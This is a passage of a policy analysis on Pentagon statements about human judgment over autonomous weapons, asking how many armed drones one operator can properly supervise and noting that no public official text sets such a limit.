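A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was particularly concerned about changes that would curtail "the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". He asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and whether DAWG had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, but none about how many vehicles an operator would supervise.

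In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive needed an update because people couldn't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Clearer definitions would help with cases like Swarm Forge, but they wouldn't limit the number of vehicles per operator, because an operator can supervise many weapons whether they count as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

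### Whether the statements are consistent

The table shows what each statement promises and whether an operator with 100 armed drones could satisfy it.

| Statement | Promise | Compatible with an N of 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Appropriate human judgment, with a limited ability to deactivate AI systems | Yes, if the judgment can cover a group of targets |
| Hicks on Replicator, August 2023 | A responsible and ethical approach | Yes |
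| "Single operator" line, undated | One person controls multiple vehicles | Yes, and it implies an N above one |
| Lieutenant General Donovan, January 2026 | A person always understands what the system is doing | Doubtful for individual drones |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | In future, a person monitors actions that AI initiates | Yes, if loose monitoring is enough |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Somebody can monitor and correct the system | Yes, if a team can share the work |
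| Pentagon reply to Bloomberg, June 2026 | A person in the loop for critical operational decisions | Depends on what counts as critical |

The doctrine and the reply to Bloomberg can both be true, because the doctrine describes what the military may do in future, while the official described what it does now. The word "always" in the reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Pentagon's own doctrine anticipates that the practice will change.

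The reply is harder to reconcile with the directive, which lets some operator-supervised autonomous weapons skip senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. These weapons select and engage targets themselves, which the official said the Pentagon's AI technologies don't do. Perhaps the official didn't count older automated defenses as AI, or was thinking only of the tools that recommend targets to commanders. Either explanation would make the statement accurate but much narrower than "always" suggests.

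The reply's implications for N depend on what "critical operational decisions" means. If the critical decision is to send 100 drones against a fleet, one person can make it in a few minutes, and the promise allows an N of 100. If each strike is a critical decision, ten operators with 1,000 targets and half an hour have 18 seconds per target, as before. The official also said that commanders are in charge of "every decision", which favors the stricter reading, although a commander can be in charge of a decision without making it personally.

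Stanley's promise is more demanding because he referred to every targeting decision. An operator supervising 100 vehicles could keep it by judging one flotilla, but not by approving 100 separate targets too quickly to examine them. Taken literally, the promise would also rule out the completely autonomous systems that the doctrine describes as possible. However, he was announcing a network of AI agents for commanders, so he may not have had drones in mind.

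Lieutenant General Donovan set what may be the highest standard for human supervision when he launched the Orchestrator contest for DAWG. According to the Defense Innovation Unit, he wanted the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", to clearly understand "what the system is doing and why". A person could approve a strike by only confirming a label on a screen, but meeting Donovan's standard would also require knowing why the software chose that target and that drone.

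The OFFSET exercise suggests this would be difficult with a swarm. One commander struggled to work out which vehicles were still active, and understanding why each was doing what it did would have taken longer. Donovan may only have meant that the commander should understand the swarm's overall plan, which is realistic. But in the same statement he said he wanted to combine attacks at "increased speed and tempo", which would leave less time to understand either the plan or what each vehicle was doing.

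These statements therefore allow an N well above one, mostly because they are vague. They conflict with it only if read strictly, as requiring someone to judge each target or understand each vehicle. Even then, one operator can manage a group of three attack drones, so officials could raise N to the levels reported in Ukraine without breaking any of these promises. Under the strict readings, they couldn't raise it to 100 except against targets that an operator can reasonably judge as a group.

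### The absence of a limit on N

None of the public official texts sets a maximum number of vehicles per operator. There is no limit in Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11, the announcement of the Orchestrator contest or the published quotations from the targeting doctrine, though most of the doctrine isn't public. NSPM-11 also orders a classified annex, which could contain a limit.

The newest plan has no public limit either. According to Vincent, the leaders of Project Agincourt described the Autonomous Warfare Command's mission in a 30 November 2026 memo as delivering "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". The mission statement covers how to build and sustain uncrewed forces but not how people will supervise them.

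Official sources occasionally give a number, though not as a limit. The Air Force's planning figure is two uncrewed jets per fighter. Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that mainly works on nuclear weapons, describes a control system on an undated page titled *One-Control Many*. The system has one operator working with a team of three to six ground and air vehicles. The operator gives the desired outcome, such as getting a camera on a target, and remains "in control at all times". This is close to the three to five vehicles Ukrainian operators have reportedly handled, but the page describes a laboratory's product and isn't Pentagon policy.

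There is a good case for letting commanders set the number. One person might comfortably supervise six underwater vehicles that surface a few times a day but be unable to supervise six munitions approaching a town together. Hunt and colleagues thought a single limit impractical. A fixed number would also become outdated as software improved, or encourage units to treat it as a target. And if the Pentagon published the maximum, an enemy would know roughly how many problems it had to create at once to overload an operator.

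This argument explains why a general policy like Directive 3000.09 doesn't set a number of vehicles per operator. It is a less convincing reason to leave that number out of the training manuals, tests and staffing plans that are supposed to put the policy into practice. A commander can use this flexibility well only if somebody has measured how performance changes as the number rises. The published experiments on supervising swarms haven't measured this for strike decisions. The services may have better data in unpublished manuals, but the Navy's drone boat squadron was still writing its manuals.

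Some evidence also suggests that the Pentagon struggles to follow its existing guidance on supervising AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four reported requirements that weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

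The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage or weren't weapons. But an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system is unlikely to know how many systems each person can monitor. The Pentagon office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February, which limited how much it could help.

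The political debate hasn't filled the gap in officials' statements about human supervision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that people in Washington were arguing in June about whether the government had adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs. That question naturally leads to whether a person or a machine makes the decision. How many decisions the person has to make is easy to overlook, but it matters because requiring human approval does little good if the approver has six seconds to decide.

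The directive's omission of a number of vehicles per operator was probably deliberate, or at least sensible. The lack of a public number at lower levels seems more likely to mean that the Pentagon hasn't worked one out. It may have classified figures that show otherwise, but officials who had tested operators with many vehicles each would have good reason to mention it when journalists asked about human control.

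Project Agincourt may force the Pentagon to choose a number of vehicles per operator. In his founding memo, Hegseth tells the office behind the project to coordinate with the services on manpower and force structure, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Any manpower plan will have to assume such a number. If nobody has set a limit by then, the Pentagon's first general figure could come from a recruiting budget instead of a test of how many strikes a person can properly judge.
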